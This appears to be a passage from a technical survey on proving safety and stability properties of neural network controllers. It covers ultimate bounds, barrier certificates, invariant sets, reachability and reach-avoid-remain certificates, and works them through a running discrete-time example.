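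The enlargement disappears if the excluded region is a sublevel set of V. *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Ultimate Boundedness of Dynamical Systems* (2015) uses V(x) = xᵀPx and excludes the ellipsoid where V is at most a given value, so the ellipsoid is invariant and attracts every trajectory. With V(x) = x₁² + 4x₂², excluding the ellipse V ≤ 0.01, which fits inside the ball of radius 0.1, would give a bound of 0.1. But the check would then fail if V did not decrease under the policy at states such as (0, 0.06), which lie inside the ball but outside the ellipse.

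The time limit (c − ℓ)/k is often very loose. In the example, V takes 161 time units to fall from 1 to 0.04, but the formula gives a limit of 1,200 because k is 0.0008, the rate at which V falls at the lower level. A version of the theorem for quadratic bounds on V accounts for V falling faster when it is larger, and gives a limit of 644.

### A sampled policy can jump out of the ball

A neural policy usually runs on a computer that reads the sensors, computes an action and holds it until the next reading. The states at these readings form a discrete-time trajectory, which can jump from inside the ball to outside it without landing on its surface, so the continuous-time proof does not apply.

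Dawson and colleagues remark in their survey that the discrete-time theory of certificates "follows similarly". That is fair when V decreases at every state except the goal, since its sublevel sets are then invariant in discrete time too. With an excluded ball, the proof needs one more inequality. The conditions are:

- *Decrease*: V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≤ −γ for every x in D with ‖x‖ ≥ μ, for some γ > 0.
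- *Exit*: V(F(x, π(x))) ≤ ℓ for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ μ.
- *Containment*: V(x) ≤ ℓ on the excluded ball, and both {V ≤ c} and the next state from any point in it lie inside D, for some c > ℓ.

The smallest usable ℓ is the larger of the maximum of V on the ball and the maximum of V over states reached in one step from the ball. The set {V ≤ ℓ} is invariant because the exit condition keeps the next value of V at most ℓ from any state inside the ball, and V decreases from any state outside it. Any trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c} reaches {V ≤ ℓ} within ⌈(c − ℓ)/γ⌉ steps. The ultimate bound is the largest distance from the goal in {V ≤ ℓ}, which is at most α₁⁻¹(ℓ).

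With fast sampling, the bound is close to the continuous-time one. If the state moves at speed at most s and the policy acts every h seconds, a state in the ball is within μ + hs of the goal at the next reading, so ℓ = α₂(μ + hs) is large enough. For V(x) = x₁² + 4x₂², μ = 0.1 and s = 1, the bound is 0.22 at h = 0.01 and 0.4 at h = 0.1. This bound applies at the readings, and the state may be up to hs farther out between them. The decrease condition must also hold for the sampled loop, where it can fail even if it holds under continuous control.

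*Passivity Degradation In Discrete Control Implementations* (2015) uses a cruder estimate for the exit. Its proof takes the largest value of V on a ball, adds the most that V can rise over a fixed number of steps, and uses the radius of the resulting sublevel set as the bound. This bound is valid but slightly larger, since the state where V rises most may not be the state where V is largest.

In discrete time, a Lyapunov function's sublevel sets can also consist of separate pieces. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs an example for a stable linear system in which every sublevel set has this form. A trajectory can jump between the pieces, so the ultimate bound has to cover all of them, including any that lie far from the goal.

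### The bound for the running example

The unstable loop x⁺ = g(x) from the first section shows how much the exit condition matters. With V(x) = |x| and μ = 0.1, the decrease condition holds because every state outside the ball moves 20% closer to the goal. Inside the ball, the state 0.05 ends up farthest from the goal, at 0.4. V is therefore at most 0.1 on the ball and at most 0.4 one step later, so ℓ and the ultimate bound are both 0.4.

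Starting from |x| = 1, the distances after each step are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.41 and 0.33, so the state is within 0.4 after five steps, and it stays there. The general formula gives an upper limit of eight steps, because V falls by at least 0.08 per step while it is above 0.4. The estimate that adds the largest rise in V to its maximum on the ball gives a bound of 0.45, because V rises by 0.35 in the jump from 0.05.

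The ultimate bound cannot be smaller than 0.4, although every trajectory eventually stays within 0.208 of the goal. Once a nonzero state has moved away from the goal, it never again comes closer than 0.08, and from there the largest jump is to 0.208. But the definition requires one T that works for all starting states within a given distance. A trajectory that starts at 0.05/8ᵏ reaches 0.4 at step k + 1, and k can be as large as we like, so no single T works for a bound below 0.4.

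The bound here is 0.4 for any excluded radius μ from 0.1 to 0.4, and a larger μ leaves the verifier fewer states at which to check the decrease. Minimizing the excluded radius is therefore not always worthwhile in discrete time, because the size of the jump may determine the bound.

### Why decrease outside the ball is not enough

The decrease condition alone gives no bound on where the policy ends up. The running example shows that a policy with verified decrease outside an excluded radius of 0.1 need not end up within 0.1.

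For example, if the loop stays the same for |x| ≥ 0.1 but its peak inside the ball rises from 0.4 to 4, the slope at the goal becomes 80, and the loop falls in a straight line from 4 at x = 0.05 to 0.08 at x = 0.1. The decrease check outside the ball still succeeds, because nothing has changed there. A trajectory that starts at 1 comes within 0.086 of the goal after eleven steps, but the twelfth step takes it to 1.19, farther away than it started. The check would also succeed with a peak of 40 or 400. If the peak lies outside D, the state can jump out of the region that was checked.

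The original loop x⁺ = g(x) also shows that the ε-Lyapunov conditions of the previous section do not guarantee ε-stability in discrete time, where the change of V over one step replaces its rate of change. Let V(x) = |x|, with an inner radius of 0.1 and ε = 0.15. V is at least 0.15 outside the outer ball, at most 0.1 inside the inner ball, and falls by at least 0.02 per step everywhere outside the inner ball. All three conditions hold, yet trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the goal reach 0.4, so the loop is not ε-stable.

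The rule can be repaired by adding one inequality. Let α be the lower limit of V outside the outer ball. From every state in the inner ball, the next state must satisfy V < α. The set {V < α} is then invariant and lies inside the outer ball, provided that the next state stays in the region under study. In the running example α equals ε, so the repaired rule works for every ε above 0.4 and correctly fails for ε = 0.15.

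### Proofs for controllers that adapt

Ultimate boundedness is the usual conclusion in adaptive neural control, where the network's weights keep changing during operation. For example, *Neural Network Adaptive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Nonnegative Dynamical Systems* (Haddad, Chellaboina and colleagues, 2008) guarantees it for both the state errors and the weights. Such a theorem does not carry over to a network with frozen weights.

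A controller with a single weight shows why. Let the plant be ẋ = px + u with p unknown, and let the controller apply u = −(1 + w)x while it updates the weight by ẇ = x². With

V = x²/2 + (p − w)²/2,

the derivative is V̇ = −x². The error in the weight contributes (p − w)x² to the first term and −(p − w)x² to the second, and the two cancel. If p = 2 and the weight is frozen at w = 0, the cancellation is gone and the loop becomes ẋ = x, which diverges. To prove a bound for a frozen network, a verifier has to check the inequalities for the weights that the network actually has.

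### A proof for a specially designed controller

Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, first analyze a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. It chooses both an action and a matrix P, which defines V as the square root of (x − x̄)ᵀP(x − x̄), where x̄ is the target state. In a linear model of the plant, the action must reduce V by at least θ‖x − x̄‖. If q limits the error of that linear model and λ̄ is the largest eigenvalue of any P the controller chooses, they derive

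V at the next step − V now ≤ −θ(‖x − x̄‖ − σ), with σ = 3√λ̄ q/θ.

V therefore falls whenever the distance exceeds σ, and they conclude that the distance is eventually at most σ. In discrete time, the decrease alone does not imply this. But they derive their inequality for states inside the ball too, so it also shows that V is at most √λ̄ σ one step after any state within distance σ. The required reduction also implies V ≥ θ‖x − x̄‖, since V cannot be negative. The eventual distance is therefore at most σ√λ̄/θ, a bound that is at least σ.

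σ is never below 3q, because V ≥ θ‖x − x̄‖ implies that √λ̄ is at least θ away from the target. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh also remark that σ can be arbitrarily small because the designer chooses θ, but a larger θ makes the controller use a larger P, and the error of the linear model limits how small the bound can be.

A neural network is then trained to imitate this controller and run faster. A follow-up paper, *A Guaranteed-Stable Neural Network Approach for Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), states that with the trained network in the loop, a ball of radius σ around the target is attractive and invariant "for some" positive σ, if θ is large enough. The paper supports the method with simulations and experiments. An engineer with a particular network would still need a value for σ, and the theorem's statement does not give a way to compute it from the weights.

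### Proofs for a fixed network

Some work on fixed policies avoids the exit problem by not excluding a ball around the goal. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) requires that, from every state that lies in a given box and has V < ρ, the next state stays in the box and V falls by at least a fixed fraction of its value. The set of these states is then invariant, and V decays exponentially. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) proves convergence to the goal for a linear plant, assuming the controller's output there is exactly zero. These methods need no exit condition, but they cannot succeed for a policy that hovers around the goal without converging to it.

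*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) excludes a neighborhood A of the goal and correctly gives its guarantee for a larger invariant set B that contains A, rather than for A itself. With a suitable network V, the difference in volume between the two sets can be made as small as desired. However, the theorem assumes that the system has a Lyapunov function, so it shows that a network can certify a convergent loop almost up to the goal. For a loop that never converges, someone would have to find V and check its conditions without any assurance from the theorem that a suitable V exists.

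In discrete time, the state can jump out of the ball around the goal, so exits need explicit treatment. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) requires the Lyapunov function to decrease outside the ball of radius ε and one of its sublevel sets to be invariant. The state therefore reaches the ball in finite time and returns to it infinitely often. The invariant set limits how far the state can jump between visits, but that limit may be as large as the whole certified region. For x⁺ = g(x) with ε = 0.1 and the invariant set |x| ≤ 1, this guarantees that the state keeps returning to within 0.1 and that |x| never exceeds 1. Adding a condition on exits from the ball lowers that limit to 0.4 at late times.

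The paper also lists convergence to an arbitrarily small ball around the origin. For a fixed ε, decrease outside the ε-ball and an invariant sublevel set are not enough to guarantee this. The running example satisfies both conditions, but its nonzero trajectories end up at least 0.08 from the goal. Convergence to smaller balls requires a further condition on behavior inside the ε-ball.

A verifier can compute the missing exit bound directly from the network. In the running example, propagating the interval from 0 to 0.1 through the policy and the plant in a single pass would give an upper limit of 0.8 on the next state. Splitting the interval into 80 pieces of width 0.00125 lowers the limit to 0.41, and finer pieces bring it as close to 0.4 as desired. The policy is odd, so the negative half gives the same limits in magnitude. The margin in the exit condition does not vanish at the goal,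 so checking it avoids the numerical trouble that led people to exclude the ball.

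## Invariant sets and barriers, proving that the state never leaves

Many safety requirements concern only where a system must not go. For example, a drone must not touch a wall, whether or not it settles at its target. For such a requirement, an engineer can ignore the goal and look for an invariant set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state.

Guaranteeing that the state never leaves a set requires neither an equilibrium nor any progress, so the policy may hover, orbit or chatter inside the set forever. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) suggest in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* that an invariant set can replace the equilibrium of traditional analysis when there are disturbances. Proving an ultimate bound also produces an invariant set, but it requires a function that decreases outside the excluded ball, which a proof of containment does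 not need.

### Barrier certificates in continuous time

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Let X_I be the set of initial states and X_U the set of unsafe states. Edwards and colleagues require

B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X_I,

B(x) > 0 for every x in X_U,

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

For B to become positive along a trajectory, it would have to cross zero with a nonnegative rate of change. The third condition rules this out, so the set {B ≤ 0} is invariant, provided that it stays away from the edge of the region under study. Inside the set, B may rise and fall.

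The inequality on the boundary is a strict form of the condition in Nagumo's theorem. When solutions are unique, a closed set is invariant if and only if the velocity at every boundary point points into the set or along its boundary. For a box, this means ẋᵢ ≤ 0 on the face where xᵢ is largest and ẋᵢ ≥ 0 on the face where it is smallest, so a box in n dimensions needs 2n checks.

Replacing "<" with "≤" in the barrier condition is safe only if the gradient of B is nonzero on the boundary. With ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, the rate of change of B is zero at x = 0, yet every trajectory that starts at a negative x eventually crosses x = 0. A ReLU network used as B has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) therefore uses conditions based on the tangent cone, the set of directions that lead into the set or along its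 boundary.

A safe system is guaranteed to have a barrier of this form only under an extra assumption, although Edwards and colleagues remark that every safe system has one. The system ẋ = 0 is safe for the initial states [0, 1] and the unsafe states [2, 3], because the state never moves. Any continuous B that separates the two sets is zero somewhere between them, and its rate of change there is zero, but the barrier condition requires it to be negative. Platzer and Qian (2026) state in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* that existence proofs for barriers assume that safety survives small changes to the dynamics.

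### What a barrier does not promise

A barrier does not show that the state approaches the goal. Suppose a policy holds the system still where |x| ≤ 0.8 and moves it inward at speed |x| − 0.8 elsewhere. With B(x) = x² − 1, B changes at a rate of −0.4 at the boundary of [−1, 1], so this interval is invariant, but a trajectory that starts at 0.8 stays there forever. In discrete time, a policy that keeps the state fixed, x⁺ = x, makes every set invariant.

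If the smallest verifiable set has a radius of one meter, the guarantee permits a permanent error of one meter. To rule out a policy that merely stays put, a proof also needs a certificate that the state arrives, which reach-and-stay methods supply.

### In discrete time the whole set matters

Because a single step can jump across the boundary, the condition has to hold everywhere in the set, as it did for practical stability:

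B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(F(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

For the unstable loop x⁺ = g(x) of the first section, checking only the boundary of [−0.3, 0.3] would miss that the state can leave the interval. The endpoints move inward to ±0.24, but the interior state 0.05 jumps to 0.4.

Apart from the goal alone, the smallest symmetric interval invariant under g is [−0.4, 0.4]. If 0 < r < 0.05, the interval [−r, r] is not invariant because g maps r to 8r. If 0.05 ≤ r < 0.4, it is not invariant because it contains 0.05, which g maps to 0.4. If r ≥ 0.4, it is invariant because g maps states of size up to 0.1 to within 0.4 of zero and moves all others 20% closer to zero.

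A verifier can test a candidate set S by dividing it into boxes. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) look, for each box, for an action that takes the whole box into S. Their neural network is part of the plant model and the action is free. A fixed policy makes the test simpler because π(x) replaces the search over actions. The verifier encloses all next states from a box in a second box and checks that the second box lies in S. Ye, Zhang and Xu prove that small enough boxes pass wherever the next state falls in the interior of S.

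The condition on the interior matters for g. With S = [−0.4, 0.4], the state 0.05 lands exactly on the boundary. Plain interval arithmetic then gives an upper limit slightly above 0.4 for the piece just to the right of 0.05, however narrow that piece is. The interval [−0.41, 0.41] passes with pieces of width 0.00125, the width used for the exit bound in the previous section. A proof by enclosures usually needs a set slightly larger than the smallest invariant set.

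Boundary checks do suffice in discrete time if the closed loop is monotone, meaning that x ≤ y in every coordinate implies F(x, π(x)) ≤ F(y, π(y)). If the lowest corner of a box does not move down and the highest does not move up, every state in the box stays in the box. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* to reduce the proof to boundary checks on finitely many cells. They certify an oscillator network with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000.

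Those numbers do not apply to an arbitrary neural policy, because in this work the network is the certificate and the system itself has to be monotone. The loop x⁺ = 0.8x is monotone, but g is not, since it falls from 0.4 to 0.08 as x increases from 0.05 to 0.1.

### Why the boundary equation is fragile

The continuous-time condition applies where B(x) is exactly zero, but a program that works with tolerances cannot isolate those states. A δ-complete solver instead checks the region |B(x)| ≤ δ around the boundary and also relaxes the inequality on the rate of change of B.

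Trajectories of the earlier loop ẋ = x(0.01 − x²) settle at ±0.1. The interval [−0.1, 0.1] is invariant because both endpoints are equilibria. With B(x) = x² − 0.01, a solver can look for a boundary state where B increases. None exists, but B's rate of change is exactly zero at x = 0.1, so that state satisfies the weakened query for every δ, and the solver may return "δ-sat" at any precision.

The work that introduced ε-stability in 2019 also proposed a condition with a margin, the Type 1 ε-barrier. It requires that

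B(x) ≤ −ε for every initial state,

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −γ for every x with B(x) = −ε, for some γ > 0.

The set {B ≤ −ε} is then invariant. The states with −ε < B(x) ≤ 0 separate this set from the unsafe states, where B is positive. The second condition still contains an equation, but it now requires B to fall at a definite rate on the boundary, which is the "strict contraction" of this rule. If the boundary is bounded, then by continuity B also falls throughout a thin belt around it, and a small enough δ keeps the solver inside that belt.

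For the same loop, take B(x) = x² − 0.0625 and ε = 0.0225, so B = −ε at |x| = 0.2. With the same δ and limit on the rate of change as in the ε-Lyapunov example, the weakened query is whether B's rate of change is at least −0.002 anywhere in the search region, which is now only the belt 0.039 ≤ x² ≤ 0.041. B falls faster than 0.0022 throughout that belt, so the solver must return "unsat", which proves that [−0.2, 0.2] is invariant.

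In the 2019 experiments, the solver dReal verified such a barrier for the time-reversed Van der Pol system, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴, and for a four-state model of an engine's fuel control. Neither system has a neural controller. A second type of ε-barrier allows the state to leave the set temporarily.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, explicitly construct the belt around the zeros of B. They repeatedly split the state space, discard pieces that provably contain no zero of B, and cover the rest with zonotopes, which are shifted linear images of a cube. B must fall at a minimum rate on every zonotope. They train B with a loss that measures violations over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that there are no violations. The method takes the dynamics as given, so it could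 treat a frozen policy as part of them if the program can also enclose the policy's output.

Platzer and Qian identify another numerical difficulty, which arises at time zero. A proof that a set is invariant must cover trajectories that start on its boundary, with no gap between them and the states outside. A simulation with error margins, however small, cannot show that such a trajectory starts inside the set. Requiring a gap at the start does not help, because the proof must then show that trajectories end with the same gap before the argument can be repeated, and the starting set is no longer the whole set.

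Platzer and Qian's example is a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. Every half second, its controller sets the velocity to 1 if the position is at most −1, to −1 if it is at least 1, and otherwise to any value between −1 and 1. A cart at −2 is on the boundary but immediately moves inward. They therefore require the state to be in the set at time zero and in its interior at every later time. They use exact algebra for a short initial period and numerical approximation after that. The theorem covers only polynomial differential equations, which excludes most neural policies. It also covers only a bounded time, but one can repeat its conclusion over infinitely many control decisions.

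### Following the reachable sets until they return

Someone who has no candidate for B can instead compute which states the closed loop can reach. The computation starts with a set R₀ of initial states. R₁ contains every state that the policy can reach from R₀ in one step, R₂ every state that it can reach from R₁ in one step, and so on. If some Rₖ lies inside R₀, the union of R₀, …, Rₖ₋₁ is invariant, because each step takes the state from one set into the next, and from Rₖ₋₁ back into R₀. The state may leave R₀ before it returns, so the intermediate sets must also avoid the unsafe states.

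For x⁺ = g(x) and R₀ = [0.04, 0.3], the exact sets are

| Step | Reachable set | Inside [0.04, 0.3]? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.08, 0.4] | no |
| 2 | [0.08, 0.32] | no |
| 3 | [0.08, 0.256] | yes |
| 4 | [0.08, 0.208] | yes |
| 5 | [0.08, 0.208] | yes |

The set returns at step 3, so the union [0.04, 0.4] is invariant. From step 4 onward the sets no longer change.

Exact reachable sets of a nonlinear system with a neural controller are intractable to compute, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) explains, so programs compute larger sets that contain them. The argument remains valid because every real trajectory still lies inside these larger sets. But each enclosure adds some excess and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the computed sets may keep growing even when the true ones shrink. Computing several steps at once avoids enclosing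 each intermediate set separately.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) applies forward reachability to a system with a neural controller, starting from positions within 9 meters and angles within 10° of zero. The computed sets shrink to a small area in the middle of the state space. The analysis also finds an invariant set, which confirms that the computed sets have converged.

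A program can also check invariance by working backward from the set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) defines the backprojection of a set as all states that the policy takes into it in one step. A set is invariant exactly when it lies inside its own backprojection. To prove this, a program needs an inner approximation of the backprojection, since an outer one may include states that the policy takes out of the set. Rober and colleagues compute outer approximations because they want to find every state that could lead to an obstacle.

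### The shape of the set limits the claim

The last row of the table describes where the running example ends up. On [0.08, 0.1], g falls from 0.208 to 0.08, and on [0.1, 0.208] it rises from 0.08 to 0.1664. So g maps [0.08, 0.208] onto itself.

Every trajectory that starts above zero enters this interval in finite time. As noted earlier, its distance from the goal eventually reaches at least 0.08 and never falls below that again. A state above 0.1 then shrinks by 20% per step until it lands between 0.08 and 0.1. Since g is odd, trajectories that start below zero end in [−0.208, −0.08].

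The smallest symmetric invariant interval is thus almost twice as wide as the region where nonzero trajectories end. The excess comes from the symmetry, because any symmetric interval that contains 0.08 also contains 0.05. Under the policy, the state jumps from 0.05 to 0.4, and no trajectory returns to 0.05 once it has moved away from the goal.

A barrier of the form B(x) = x² − c can describe only symmetric intervals, so it cannot prove a bound below 0.4. The polynomial

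B(x) = (x² − 0.08²)(x² − 0.208²)

is at most zero exactly on the two outer intervals, and it proves that their union is invariant. Suppose that the system starts between 0.1 and 0.2 and that every state beyond 0.3 is unsafe. The second barrier proves safety and the first cannot. For a start at 0.05 no barrier can do so, since that trajectory really does reach 0.4.

Rober and colleagues describe a similar problem with forward reachability near an obstacle. If some trajectories pass above it and others below, a single convex set that covers both groups also covers the obstacle, and the program reports a collision that cannot happen.

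In higher dimensions, the proportions of a set also affect whether it is invariant. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which a box centered on the origin is invariant if the ratio of its sides is between 1/2 and 5/2. This condition covers a square but not a box three times as wide as it is high.

For a system with position p and velocity v, no policy can make an axis-aligned box invariant unless the box allows only v = 0. Because ṗ = v, a state on the face where p is largest leaves the box if v > 0, and a state on the face where p is smallest leaves if v < 0. The box therefore fails Nagumo's condition whatever action the policy takes.

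### A frozen controller with eight states

Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid this obstacle by changing coordinates. A box in the new coordinates is a slanted box, or parallelotope, in the old ones. They test the method on two vehicles in a plane, with eight state variables in all. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the follower track the leader. They trained the network to imitate an optimizing controller and then kept its weights fixed. Without disturbances, the leader settles about 0.01 from the origin, so no one could prove that it converges to the exact goal.

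The method also has to account for how the action depends on the state. A cruder check lets the action take any value that the policy produces anywhere in the set. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the policy u = −0.4x on [−1, 1], this check allows u = 0.4 at x = 1, which gives a next state of 1.6, although the real next state is 0.8. The check fails on every symmetric interval around zero, however small. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the network between two linear functions of the state with the same slope. In the example, this keeps the −0.4x term, which cancels part of the 1.2x.

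They then bound the velocity at each face of the slanted box, allowing for disturbance accelerations of up to 0.005 on each vehicle along each axis. If the signs of these bounds show that the state cannot leave through any face, the box is invariant. Moving the faces according to the bounds produces a sequence of smaller invariant boxes, and running the calculation backward produces larger ones. The first box took 0.38 seconds to verify, and the whole family of 93 took 40.28 seconds. These times are for a network that acts continuously; checking the faces would not be enough for a sampled policy.

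Some later work trains the controller and the invariant set together. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, extend the method to more general polytopes and adjust the network until the signs are right. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a controller for a double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a velocity, to keep the state in a nonconvex set, and training succeeded after 625 iterations. According to the paper, some sets cannot become invariant under any controller. If the weights are frozen, an engineer whose set fails the check can change only the set.

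## Reach-and-stay certificates, arriving in a set and remaining there

An invariant set contains every trajectory that starts inside it, but a trajectory that starts outside may never arrive. An engineer who claims that a policy brings the system to its target and keeps it there must therefore prove both parts. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves that programs and machines meet their specifications, often define the target as a set. A policy that hovers inside this set fully meets its specification, so nobody has to prove that the system converges to a point.

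### Region stability

Podelski and Wagner (2006), in *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, start from a heating system that should bring a plant's temperature to between 20 and 25 degrees and keep it there. The temperature moves toward 100 degrees when the heater is on and toward zero when it is off. Neither mode has an equilibrium in the permitted range, so the temperature has to oscillate. It may not rise steadily at the start, because the heater's engine sometimes overheats, which switches the heater off.

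They call a system stable with respect to a region R if every trajectory eventually stays in R:

for every trajectory there is a time t₀ such that x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ t₀.

They describe asymptotic stability as this property for every interval around the goal, however small, but that covers only attraction and not stability.

Region stability is weaker than an ultimate bound because t₀ may differ between trajectories, with no upper limit that holds for all of them. The loop x⁺ = g(x) from the first section has no ultimate bound below 0.4, but each of its trajectories eventually enters [−0.208, 0.208] and stays there, so the loop is region stable with respect to that interval. It is not region stable with respect to [−0.1, 0.1], because one trajectory cycles forever through the states 0.086, 0.168, 0.135 and 0.108 (rounded).

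Simulation can rarely prove or disprove a reach-and-stay claim, because a state outside R when the run ends may still enter later and stay, and a state inside R may still leave.

To prove region stability, Podelski and Wagner look for a *strong attractor*, a region that every trajectory reaches and then never leaves. This condition is stricter than region stability. The swings of a lightly damped pendulum eventually become smaller than any given size, so the pendulum is region stable with respect to a small interval of positions. But it swings through that interval many times before it stays there, so the interval is not a strong attractor. The set of states with little energy, which depends on velocity as well as position, is a strong attractor, although Podelski and Wagner say that this pendulum has none. In the loop x⁺ = g(x), the interval [−0.4, 0.4] is a strong attractor, but [−0.208,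 0.208] is not, because the state 0.05 jumps out of it to 0.4.

Their algorithm borrows from proofs that a computer program terminates. It first computes which pairs of states a trajectory can visit, one after the other, in the same mode of the system. For pairs outside R, it searches for nonnegative functions that decrease from the earlier state to the later one. For one group of pairs in the heating example, the plant's temperature serves as this function. The algorithm then checks that R is invariant, and returns "yes" or "don't know".

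Podelski and Wagner (2007) implemented the approach in a tool in *A Method and a Tool for Automatic Verification of Region Stability*. In both papers, the user supplies the region. In *P-stable abstractions of hybrid systems*, Becchi, Cimatti and Zaffanella (2024) instead compute the stability regions and how external inputs move the system between them.

### Reach-while-avoid

A certificate can prove arrival without computing pairs of states. Edwards and colleagues set out three requirements of increasing strength for continuous time, all of which include safety. They use these sets:

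- X_I, the initial states;
- X_S, the safe states, with every state outside X_S unsafe;
- X_G, the goal set, which the state has to reach;
- X_F, the final set, in which the state has to remain.

*Reach-while-avoid* is the weakest. For every start in X_I there must be a finite time T such that the state is in X_S from time 0 to T and in X_G at time T. The certificate is a function V that satisfies, for some γ > 0,

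V(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X_I,

V(x) > 0 for every x on the boundary of X_S,

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −γ for every x in X_S with V(x) ≤ 0 that lies outside X_G.

The first two inequalities place a zero level of V between the initial states and the edge of the safe set. The third makes V fall at a rate of at least γ until the state reaches X_G, so V cannot become positive before then and the state cannot reach the edge. Because V is continuous, it has a lowest value on the closed and bounded set X_S and cannot fall forever at this rate. The state must therefore enter X_G in finite time.

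A strict decrease without the constant γ would not guarantee arrival in finite time. In the loop ẋ = −x, the function x² decreases everywhere except at zero, but a trajectory that starts at 1 never reaches zero.

For discrete time, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use similar conditions. V must have a lower bound, and there must be numbers c < d and γ > 0 such that

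V(x) ≤ c for every initial state,

V(x) ≥ d for every unsafe state,

V(F(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) − γ for every x outside X_G with V(x) ≤ c.

The second condition covers every unsafe state and not only the boundary, as discrete time requires.

Neither version restricts what happens after the state reaches X_G. Suppose the loop x⁺ = g(x) starts within 0.12 of the goal, X_G is [−0.1, 0.1], and every state at distance 0.15 or more is unsafe. All three discrete-time conditions hold with V(x) = |x|, c = 0.12, d = 0.15 and γ = 0.02. But a trajectory that starts at 0.105 moves to 0.084, which is in X_G, and then to 0.182, which is unsafe.

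Mandal and colleagues define their task as avoiding unsafe states at all times, but their inequalities guarantee this only until the system first reaches the goal. This is enough when the run ends on arrival, as in spacecraft docking, but not when the policy has to hold a position.

### Reach-and-stay-while-avoid

The next requirement is that X_F contains a set X_G such that every trajectory from X_I stays safe until it reaches X_G, and then stays in X_F forever. Since X_F lies inside the safe set, these trajectories are safe at all times.

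The certificate keeps the first two reach-while-avoid inequalities. In the third, X_F replaces X_G, so V has to fall until the state reaches X_F. Two further inequalities control what happens inside X_F. For some constant β < 0,

V(x) > β for every x on the boundary of X_F,

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −γ for every x in X_F outside the interior of {V ≤ β}.

The last inequality ensures that V keeps decreasing inside X_F until it reaches β. A trajectory may enter X_F while V is still above β and leave again, but V keeps decreasing, so the state eventually reaches the set {V ≤ β} within X_F. It cannot then leave this set, because V decreases where V = β and is greater than β on the boundary of X_F. The set is therefore invariant and serves as X_G. Since V starts at or below zero and decreases at a rate of at least γ, the state arrives within time |β|/γ.

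This resembles the proof of an ultimate bound, with {V ≤ β} as the inner sublevel set. But V need not have its minimum at any particular point, and the user can choose sets of any shape. A policy that ends in a limit cycle satisfies the requirement if X_F contains the cycle. Proving convergence to the cycle itself would require a function tailored to that cycle, which Edwards and colleagues consider impractical unless the cycle's location is known.

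The user chooses X_F but not the inner set. The loop ẋ = x(0.01 − x²) from the previous sections shows this, with initial states up to distance 0.9, safe states up to distance 1, and X_F = [−0.5, 0.5]. The function V(x) = x² − 0.9 works with β = −0.7, which gives an inner set of radius 0.447, and also with β = −0.86, which gives one of radius 0.2. Both values of β prove the same specification. Edwards and colleagues train V first, then search for a β that satisfies the remaining inequalities, and return to training if they find none, so they learn the size and shape of the inner set only at the end.

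They give these conditions for continuous time only. In discrete time, as with the ultimate bound, the proof also needs an exit condition that one step from the inner set must end in the inner set. For x⁺ = g(x) and V(x) = |x| − 1, β must be at least −0.6, which gives a radius of at least 0.4, so X_F must be larger than [−0.4, 0.4].

### Reach-avoid-remain

*Reach-avoid-remain* lets the user choose X_G and X_F in advance. Every trajectory must stay safe until it reaches X_G and must then remain in X_F, though it may leave X_G.

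This approach requires a second function, B, in addition to V. V is a reach-while-avoid certificate for X_G, so it guarantees that the state reaches X_G. B is a barrier certificate as in the previous section, with X_G as the set of initial states and the boundary of X_F as the set to avoid, so it guarantees that the state then stays in X_F. Edwards and colleagues use two functions because training them separately is easier than finding one function that provides both guarantees.

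| Requirement | Sets the user chooses | After arrival | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid | X_I, X_S, X_G | No guarantee | V |
| Reach-and-stay-while-avoid | X_I, X_S, X_F | The state stays in X_F, and in an inner set found with V | V and a level β |
| Reach-avoid-remain | X_I, X_S, X_G, X_F | The state may leave X_G but stays in X_F | V and B |

For the loop x⁺ = g(x), every trajectory from [−1, 1] reaches [−0.1, 0.1] and afterwards stays within [−0.41, 0.41]. V(x) = |x| proves arrival because it falls by at least 0.02 per step outside [−0.1, 0.1]. B(x) = |x| − 0.41 proves containment because [−0.41, 0.41] is invariant, as the previous section showed. No pair of functions can prove that every trajectory remains in [−0.1, 0.1] after reaching it, because some trajectories leave.

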